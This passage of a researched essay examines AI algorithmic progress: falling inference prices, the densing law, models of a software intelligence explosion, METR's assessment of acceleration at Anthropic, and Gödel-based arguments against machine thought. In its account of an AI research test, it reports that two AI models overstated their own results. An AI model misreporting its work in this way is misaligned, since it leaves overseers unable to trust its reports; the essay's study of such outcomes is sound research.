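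For a trend like Moore's law, it matters more whether the gains from data can continue. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from Common Crawl, the same public archive of web pages, and they warn that selecting from a fixed stock can yield only limited gains. Developers can get around this limit by paying experts to write examples or by generating synthetic text. Millidge gives these methods much of the credit for recent progress, but Patel and Han did not test them. In 2025, Millidge also saw signs that architectures and optimizers were starting to matter more again, and thought they might become the main source of progress as the easy gains from data ran out.

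## Prices for a fixed level of performance

AI companies rarely disclose how much computation their models use, but they do publish prices. Researchers can therefore calculate what it costs to reach a given score on a benchmark and follow how that cost falls. Prices are evidence about inference, and only indirectly about training. The price of answering a question is the product of four quantities:

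price per question = tokens × operations per token × cost per operation × markup

Better algorithms can lower the price of a fixed level of performance, because a model may need fewer tokens to reach an answer, or a small model may do as well as a larger one. The price also depends on the cost per operation and the company's markup. The cost per operation depends on the price of chips and electricity and on how much of the chips' capacity the company uses. The markup is the price divided by the company's cost, and it is below 1 if the company sells at a loss. A falling price measures algorithmic progress only after researchers have removed the effects of hardware and markups.

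### Epoch AI's estimate of 13-fold a year

*The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report by Roodman and Emberson (2026), estimates how quickly the price of a given score has fallen since 2023 on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price of a score at any date is the cost of the cheapest way to reach it. The options include different models, reasoning settings and token limits, according to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026).

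The price of a given score fell by an average of 47 percent a quarter. At that rate, the price halves in just over three months and falls 13-fold in a year, to about 8 percent of the original (0.53⁴). The rate varies by subject. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report annual price falls of 7- to 10-fold for game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

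In one example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, for about $0.30 per question. (The source gives its release date as January 31, 2025, which is when the smaller o3-mini came out.) Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold drop in price.

Roodman and Bye also find that the price of AI has fallen four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, six times faster than that of computing, 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries and 54 times faster than that of electricity. These ratios compare how many times each price halved in a given period, so they can be converted into yearly rates.

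| Technology | Yearly fall in price | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | 13-fold | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
| Computing, 1940–2001 | 1.5-fold | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries, 1991–2024 | 1.15-fold | 5 years |
| Electricity, century to 1973 | 1.05-fold | 15 years |

AI has the shortest record of the five. Its price fell 13-fold a year for three years, or about 11 halvings, while the price of computing fell by a factor of hundreds of billions over six decades, or about 38. Roodman and Bye have coarser evidence that the AI trend goes back to late 2021, but TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape...* (2026) notes that the figures before 2023 are partly extrapolated.

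The price of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall is a shrinking markup. Progress can also come in jumps. TechSpot reports that costs on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, hardly changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

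### A price cut without a new model

The Luna example shows how much a company's pricing decisions can matter. Artificial Analysis (2026) had published test results for Luna by July 9, 2026. On July 30, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). Roodman and Bye's period of just under 18 months ends around then, so their $0.0004 probably reflects the new price. At the old price, each question would have cost about $0.002, and the cost would have fallen 145-fold since early 2025. The price cut would then account for about a quarter of the halvings in the example.

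OpenAI credits its lower prices to more efficient models and software. It quantifies two gains in serving efficiency, a 20 percent reduction in the cost of serving the model and a 15 percent increase in token-generation efficiency. Even if these gains multiply, they would account for only a 1.44-fold price cut, whereas OpenAI cut the price fivefold. Other efficiency gains or a lower markup could explain the rest.

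A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain some of the fall in prices. A constant subsidy would lower prices without changing how fast they fall. The measured rate of decline would be too high only if the subsidy had grown relative to costs.

### Dividing out hardware and markups

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate the contribution of algorithms. They used archived copies of Artificial Analysis's price lists from April 2024 to November 2025, taking the cheapest provider of each model. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests, so a model that reasons at length counts as expensive even if each token is cheap. They then dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, and fitted this formula:

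log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score is ln(score/(1 − score)), which magnifies differences between scores near 0 or 100 percent. The coefficient β₂ gives the change in price over time at a fixed score.

To reduce the effect of markups, they repeated the analysis with open models only. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. Finally, they adjusted for hardware improvement. They assumed that the hardware cost of a fixed amount of computing falls 30 percent a year, so they divided by 1/0.7, or 1.43. On GPQA Diamond, this lowers the result from 4.6 to 3.2.

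| Yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open models | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Open models, after dividing out hardware | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 90 percent interval for the row above | 1.5 to 6.8 | 1.4 to 7.9 |

The choice of hardware estimate makes little difference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the hardware component at about 1.3-fold, which would leave 3.5-fold for algorithms. Epoch AI's more recent figure of 49 percent more performance per dollar each year would leave 3.1-fold.

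The choice of models affects the estimate far more. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open models, even those that an earlier model had beaten on score and price, the GPQA figure fell to 0.85 after the hardware adjustment, which would mean that algorithms had become slightly less efficient. They point out that many developers optimize for other goals, such as speed, so these models don't show what was possible at the lowest cost. The result also depends on the score. Before any adjustment for hardware or markups, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

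These rates are much lower than those in Epoch AI's earlier *LLM inference price trends*, which found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. That analysis used the price per token, which doesn't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models produce. Gundlach and colleagues also had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark and left out the earliest years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

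Statistical choices can make an even larger difference when there is little data. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every...* fitted lines to the results of one coding benchmark in three ways and got halving times of 2.4, 1.4 and 1.0 months. The slowest implies that costs fall 31-fold each year, and the fastest about 3,200-fold.

### What the threefold estimate still includes

Prices of open models can still be well above cost. *Observations about LLM inference pricing* cites figures from DeepSeek, one of the cheapest providers of its own models, that imply a theoretical profit of 545 percent over cost, or prices about 6.5 times cost. If a competitor began selling the same service at cost, the price would fall 6.5-fold without any technical improvement, the same drop that about 19 months of progress at 3.2-fold a year would produce.

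Gundlach and colleagues also use "algorithmic" in a broad sense that includes better training data, mixture of experts and distillation. A distilled model can be cheap to run because someone else paid to train the larger model it learned from. A threefold gain in inference efficiency therefore does not mean that researchers found architectures three times as efficient.

Price declines also reflect better use of hardware. In a November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Jason Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the arithmetic capacity of its chips grew 2.6-fold. The two differ because memory and communication between chips also limit how fast a model runs. Per unit of arithmetic speed, hardware became about 1.8 times as good at inference. If the same had been true in 2024 and 2025, dividing the 3.2-fold estimate by 1.8 would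 leave about 1.8-fold a year for algorithms. Excluding gains from software that keeps chips busier would lower that figure further, and Byrnes argues that such gains cannot keep compounding.

All these estimates measure catch-up progress, the fall in the cost of matching a level of performance already reached. The cost of running a benchmark's record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because record-setting models were larger or reasoned for longer. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant, models on the price-performance frontier improved about half as fast on GPQA Diamond. Holding cost constant slowed progress in mathematics by only about 15 percent.

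### Why broader price indexes fall more slowly

Economists who study the whole market find much slower declines. Zhu estimated that the price per token for models of equal ability fell about 40 percent a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026. The estimate is based on 21,024 posted prices and a scale of ability derived from 4,605 benchmark scores. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives more weight to heavily used models and finds a fall of 71 percent a year, or 3.4-fold, from February 2024 to October 2026.

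These indexes include many models that a buyer looking for the lowest price would avoid, whereas Epoch AI follows only the cheapest way to reach each score. They also measure the price per token, so they miss savings from models that need fewer tokens. Zhu found no clear decline in the price per completed task, but the token data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so Zhu says the data are too limited to test Epoch AI's result.

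In both studies, most of the decline comes from new models, while existing models' prices hardly change. Technical progress therefore probably explains much of the decline, although a company can also accept a lower markup when it launches a model. Zhu's index fell in steps, with half the total change coming in February and September 2025, and it did not fall between January and July 2026. These steps don't fit a smooth trend, but a year and a half is too short to show whether they would average out over a longer period.

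### The densing law

*Densing Law of LLMs*, by Chaojun Xiao and colleagues, avoids prices and asks how many parameters a model needs. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance. Density is the effective count divided by the actual count. If a model with 3 billion parameters performs as well as a reference model with 9 billion, its density is 3.

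To find the effective number of parameters, Xiao and colleagues trained small models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and estimated how the loss on test answers falls as model size and the amount of training text increase. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to benchmark scores. With this curve, they could convert a model's score to a loss and calculate how large a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to be to reach that loss.

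They applied this method to 29 open models that had not gone through post-training, using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density at each date followed

ln(maximum density) = A × t + B

A was about 0.0073 per day, so density doubled about every 95 days (ln 2/0.0073). *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"...*, from Tsinghua University, reports a later estimate of 3.5 months for February 2023 to April 2025. At that rate, the number of parameters a model needs for the same performance falls by a factor of about 11 each year.

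Xiao and colleagues also report that density on one benchmark grew faster after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, doubling about every 95 days instead of every 144. They attribute the change to more investment and more open models. A single change in the growth rate is not evidence of a double exponential.

Higher density makes models cheaper to run, but it does not explain the whole fall in prices. Xiao and colleagues found that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell 267-fold, from $20 per million tokens in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024. If density doubled every 3.3 months, as they estimate after rounding, it would have grown about 67-fold over those 20 months. The remaining factor of four must come from other sources, such as more efficient serving software, cheaper chips and lower markups.

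*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found no clear improvement in factual recall among models of the same size, which is the strongest evidence against a general densing law. The law therefore seems to describe progress in some abilities rather than in intelligence as a whole.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the choice of benchmarks, and that developers may have trained some models on similar questions. They also found that shrinking a large model by pruning or distillation usually lowered its density. Among the shrunken models they examined, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the model it came from.

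### Cheaper to run but not cheaper to train

A developer can get the same performance from a model that is cheaper to run, without any new method, by training a smaller model on more text. The DeepMind scaling law predicts a loss of 1.94 for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It predicts the same loss for a model one-eighth that size trained on 14 times as much text.

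| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 8.75 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Training compute | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Relative operations per token when running | 8 | 1 |

The small model performs equally well with an eighth of the parameters, so its density is eight times as high. Running it takes about an eighth as many operations per token, but training it takes 1.8 times as many operations in total. Using density to measure algorithmic progress in training would therefore show an eightfold gain, even though training compute rose.

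Developers have spent more on training to make their models cheaper to run, which can save money overall for a company that expects to answer billions of questions. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to more and better training data, and note that Meta trained the first Llama models on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the 3.2-fold yearly gain in inference efficiency as consistent with the similar rate for pretraining. The two rates may agree partly because some improvements, such as mixture of experts, reduce both kinds of computation. But training smaller models on more text would raise the inference figure without reducing training compute, and longer reasoning would lower it even if training had become more efficient.

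## Whether AI research speeds up its own progress

The modern case for accelerating progress starts from the prospect that AI systems will do AI research, and does not depend on Kurzweil's assumption that people keep buying more computers. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would then find still better algorithms. I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion", as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts. A software intelligence explosion is one that happens with a fixed stock of hardware. Whether the loop would speed up or fade depends largely on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

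### The returns to research

Recent models of the loop use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is above zero, because researchers find the easiest ideas first, so the same effort raises efficiency by a smaller percentage as A grows. The returns to research, r, equal λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

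Once AI systems running on fixed hardware do all the research, doubling their efficiency also doubles the research effort, so R is proportional to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises as A grows if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

Suppose AI systems doing AI research take 12 months to double the total amount of research ever done, without duplicating any work. If r is 2, efficiency quadruples in that time. The next doubling requires twice as much research, but the systems now work four times as fast, so it takes 6 months. If r is 0.5, efficiency rises only 1.41-fold, and the next doubling takes 17 months.

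| Doubling of cumulative research | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months, efficiency 1.4 | 12 months, efficiency 2 | 12 months, efficiency 4 |
| Second | 17 months, efficiency 2 | 12 months, efficiency 4 | 6 months, efficiency 16 |
| Third | 24 months, efficiency 2.8 | 12 months, efficiency 8 | 3 months, efficiency 64 |
| Fourth | 34 months, efficiency 4 | 12 months, efficiency 16 | 1.5 months, efficiency 256 |

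If r is 2, the intervals add up to no more than 24 months, so efficiency becomes infinite after two years. Nobody expects that to happen, and the model would fail before then. If r is only slightly above 1, the acceleration is hard to notice. At 1.07, each doubling of research takes about 5 percent less time than the last, and efficiency becomes infinite after 21 years.

A high r produces acceleration only if the technology also does the research. Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips imply an r of about 5, since density grew 35 percent a year while research effort grew about 7 percent. Density still grew at a roughly steady rate under Moore's law, because denser chips did not replace the engineers who designed them.

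The model also rarely produces a double exponential. Growth is exponential when r is exactly 1, and any value above 1 produces growth that reaches infinity in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that double-exponential growth occurs in a narrow range between these two cases, for example when dA/dt equals A × log(A). That could happen if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, but a little duplicated work would prevent it.

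The same essay argues that infinite growth is less likely because of a neglected factor, the time each trip around the feedback loop takes. Growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the loop time shrinks rapidly toward zero. In the table, the fourth doubling at r = 2 takes six weeks, but a large training run can take longer. Progress could still be faster than exponential until developers could no longer shorten the loop.

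### Estimating r from past growth

If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies 2.4-fold. The logarithms are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07.

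The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the 3.2-fold yearly fall in inference prices after adjusting for hardware improvements, because the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference. The other half is divided among the statistical estimate for language models, the one for image recognition, and the small part of the gain in the retraining experiments that does not depend on scale.

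The result depends heavily on the inputs chosen. The first row below is Tadepalli's baseline, and the other rows use alternative inputs that the paper lists.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research inputs | r |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, 2.5-fold | Staff of leading companies, 2.4-fold | 1.07 |
| Inference prices, 3.2-fold | Staff of leading companies, 2.4-fold | 1.36 |
| Language model pretraining, 2.7-fold | Staff of leading companies, 2.4-fold | 1.15 |
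| Scale-independent changes only, 1.09-fold | Staff of leading companies, 2.4-fold | 0.10 |
| Weighted average, 2.5-fold | Staff and experiment compute, 3.2-fold | 0.80 |
| Weighted average, 2.5-fold | Research and engineering staff across the sector, 1.23-fold | 4.4 |

Errors in the efficiency estimates, including the bias that Whitfill identified from differences between developers, directly affect r, as do errors in counting researchers. The data also cover different periods. The staff figures mostly begin in late 2022, the price data cover only April 2024 to November 2025, and the language model estimate covers 2012 to 2023.

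Tadepalli collects earlier estimates, with central values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1.

### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

The standard equation treats a better AI system as equivalent to more researchers. Tadepalli objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model therefore divides research into many tasks that depend on one another. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much AI accomplishes on them per unit of compute.

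Neither efficiency nor capability improvements can sustain an explosion alone. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but research is still held up by the tasks that people have to do. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of improvement therefore has its own rate of return, and both returns must exceed 1 for an explosion to continue. The efficiency return is the 1.07 above. For the capability return, consider the most research that people could support if AI labor were unlimited. The return is the number of times this maximum doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

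Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 percent of that growth to software and the rest to more training compute. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that AI cannot yet do. The resulting capability return is 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

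The calculation relies on little data about long tasks. Tadepalli starts the fit at four hours, and only 15 of the tasks with measured times are longer than that. Starting it at one hour instead would lower the capability return to about 1.4.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from their plausible ranges. In 49 percent of them, the returns for efficiency and capability both exceeded 1, which means that acceleration would sustain itself. Only the efficiency return fell short in 37 percent, only the capability return in 7 percent, and both in the remaining 7 percent. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges were chosen to span the published evidence, much of which dates from before AI did a significant share of research.

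Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 percent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurred in 85 percent of the draws in the fastest fifth.

The model has two other limits that could make it too pessimistic about acceleration. It assumes people always keep some share of the tasks, so it can't describe research that AI has fully automated. It also treats better judgment about which experiments to run only as greater efficiency, although other forecasters expect superhuman judgment to be a major cause of acceleration.

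### How scale dependence inflates r

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with training compute. Methods like this raise measured efficiency whenever companies enlarge their training runs. During a software intelligence explosion, training compute would stay nearly constant, so efficiency would no longer grow in this way. An estimate of r based on past growth would therefore be too high.

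The correction could be large. In the retraining experiments, the gain was 20-fold at a fixed 10¹⁶ FLOP and 3,360-fold in total. Counted in doublings, the first is 37 percent of the second, so the correction would reduce an r of 2 to 0.74.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but expects the effect to be small in companies' own measurements. In his hypothetical example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and, using better methods, with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It can calculate the year's gain from the finished 2026 model, or from a smaller model trained with the 2026 methods and the 2025 compute budget.

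| | Finished 2026 model | 2026 methods at 2025 compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Compute the 2025 methods would need to match it | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Gain over the year | 3.3-fold | 2.5-fold |

Only the second calculation simulates a period of constant compute. Davidson guesses that companies use the first, but the exaggeration is small because compute has only tripled between the two models. It is much larger over a long period. In another invented example, mixture of experts cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at first and by a factor of 4 after training runs have grown a thousandfold, and an analyst mistakenly uses the factor of 4.

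A small bias matters when r is close to 1. Measured in doublings, a 2.5-fold gain is 76 percent of a 3.3-fold one, so an r of 1.2 from the first calculation would become 0.91 with the second. Davidson's reply applies to measurements a year or less apart, while the public estimate for language models covers eleven years. He wants companies to publish the data needed for the second calculation.

Scale dependence might also be a reason to expect faster progress in the future. Forethought suggests that larger training runs make new kinds of improvement possible and easier to notice. An intelligence explosion that began when training runs had reached 10³² FLOP could draw on methods that give no benefit at 10²⁷. Past progress at small scales would then be a poor guide to future progress, which could be faster or slower.

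### Limits from experiment compute

AI companies need chips for experiments as well as for running AI systems that do research, and Tadepalli's model leaves experiments out. If more thinking can't make up for a shortage of chips, a growing population of these AI researchers would spend much of its time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labor can replace compute in AI research. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is zero when labor cannot replace compute at all and rises as replacement gets easier. Counting all research compute, they found an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute a weak constraint. When they considered only experiments at the scale of the largest models, the estimate was −0.10, statistically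 indistinguishable from zero. An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would be possible under the first estimate but unlikely under the second.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments each month. This helps less if small experiments are uninformative and researchers have to test each idea at full size.

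Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much compute researchers have used to develop new methods. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used for experiments in the papers that introduced them. The transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training compute, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently.

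Half of the innovations would have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. But the compute researchers used per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continued, the median innovation would use 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. Barnett found that experiments were larger where researchers had more hardware, so part of the growth may reflect the hardware they had rather than what they needed.

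His totals are also too low, because they leave out failed experiments and much of the later work that confirmed that the methods work in large models. Counting each innovation once ignores differences in their value. A company that could develop half the innovations might make far more or far less than half the progress, depending on which half.

### Limits on dividing the work

Even with enough chips, a million AI researchers may not finish a project much faster than a thousand. The standard equation allows for duplicated work through λ, but it assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten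 minutes, because they would have to design, install and test improvements in sequence.

AI research also has steps that must happen in order. Each step of a training run needs the result of the previous one, so adding chips lets researchers run more experiments at once but can't make a single experiment arbitrarily fast. Researchers also have to divide up promising directions, learn from one another's results and combine their work. AI systems may be better at this than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their records. Trammell expects this to bring a large but limited one-time improvement.

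He adds a variable to the model for the technology that lets researchers work in parallel. If this technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual condition on r still holds. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

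In Trammell's model, an r below 1 therefore still rules out an explosion, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Few people have tried to measure how well AI research can be done in parallel. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large teams of AI agents a fixed period to improve training on NanoGPT, then finding the team size at which additional agents mostly repeat one another's work.

### Signs of acceleration in benchmark scores

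The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own progress would be that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance halves in less and less time as AI does more of the research. Nobody has published measurements that show this. The evidence so far comes from benchmark scores, programmers' output and a test of whether AI can invent a training method, none of which measures how much compute a given level of performance requires.

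Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures of AI ability: Epoch AI's general index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. For each measure, it fitted eight curves to the early data and tested how well they predicted the results of later models, mainly over the following six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity in finite time. The analysis used the logarithm of the time horizon, so an exponential curve for that measure would mean that the horizon itself grew double-exponentially.

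The first three measures had sped up. The best predictor overall was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, with a jump between them and the second line two to three times as steep. Those lines describe a single change of pace, but several curves that keep bending upward predicted almost as well, so the data can't rule out continuing acceleration.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers have not trained for. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. Using more compute for training and longer reasoning also raises scores, so faster growth in ability need not mean faster algorithmic progress.

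### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, a leading AI company, between August and October 2026 to look for acceleration. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

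METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up relies heavily on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

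METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Better methods or data are therefore likely causes, but the index does not show how much compute they saved.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

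The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic's acceleration might instead be a gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI made earlier. The scores of OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and the scores of Anthropic's models did the same only in late 2025. Each company has sped up only once, and a second speed-up at either would be harder to explain this way. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

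Faster progress would not be enough to determine r. Suppose AI tools doubled a company's research effort once. In Jones's equation, progress would speed up by at most a factor of two, then gradually slow toward its earlier rate as ideas became harder to find. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement would have to add enough research effort to produce the next.

### Help with research and the invention of new methods

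Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from this that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers. The inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it. If AI multiplies each researcher's work, headcount understates the growth in research effort, which is the denominator of r, and an r calculated from headcount is too high.

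In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI can come up with a new training method on its own. They chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and asked models that had never seen it to find an equally good method. The models could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human-designed technique's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the technique, did better but did not fully solve the task.

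This test comes closest to algorithmic progress because it requires a new training method, but it measures improvement in performance rather than compute saved, and it covers only one invention. The weak results don't rule out a real speed-up at Anthropic, since AI can write code and run experiments while people still supply most of the ideas. In Tadepalli's model, the speed-up would then continue only if AI also took over finding new ideas quickly enough.

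## Arguments that thought is not computation

Forecasts of algorithmic progress usually assume that better algorithms can keep making AI systems more capable. Some philosophers and scientists deny this, arguing that human thinking involves something no algorithm has, so AI will fall short of human thought no matter how much computation developers use.

An argument that thought is not computation may set a limit on performance rather than on efficiency. The proven minimum number of comparisons for sorting is a limit on efficiency, because no method can use fewer but any computer can make that many. A limit on performance is one that no amount of computation can overcome. Suppose that no algorithm can work out the answers to 5 percent of the questions on an exam. Apart from lucky guesses, no AI system would score above 95 percent, but the compute needed to score 80 percent could still halve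 every eight months. A performance limit would eventually stop frontier progress, while catch-up progress below it could continue at any speed.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

The best-known argument, from the philosopher J. R. Lucas's *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), relies on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel about formal systems, which consist of axioms and fixed rules for deriving sentences. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. For any consistent formal system that covers simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in this system".

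If the system proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G. G is true because it means that the system has no proof of G.

Lucas's argument then runs as follows:

1. A machine has a fixed set of basic operations and starting assumptions, so the sentences it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
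2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot produce its own Gödel sentence as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. The person can do something the machine cannot, so the person's mind is not that machine.

The same reasoning applies to any other machine. An engineer could add the missing sentence as a new axiom, but the improved machine would have a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine that kept adding its own Gödel sentences by a fixed rule would be unable to prove another one.

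Alan Turing had already objected that a person who outdoes one machine in this way has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are better. He granted that machines can outdo people in nearly all respects, and called the question they cannot answer "rather niggling, even trivial".

The weak point is the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the system is consistent, G is true, and his second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. To know that G is true, the person must therefore know that the machine is consistent. If the machine is supposed to be the person's own mind, this means knowing that their own reasoning is consistent. Lucas thought people could reasonably claim this, because they treat their contradictions as mistakes and correct them, whereas an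 inconsistent formal system can prove any sentence.

Chalmers (1995) gives the standard reply in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. Suppose that some formal system F captures human reasoning and is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. People should then be able to prove that if F is consistent, its Gödel sentence G is true, but unable to prove that F is consistent. This is unsurprising, because F could be as complicated as the brain. Mathematicians can see that the Gödel sentences of simple systems are true because they understand those systems, but they have no reason to expect to be able to do the same for a system that describes their own minds.

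### Penrose's answer

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* and *Shadows of the Mind*, and Penrose (1996) defends it against nine critics. His basic conclusion is that mathematicians do not use an algorithm that they could know to be sound. This leaves room for the standard reply that they use an unknowable one, which he then tries to rule out.

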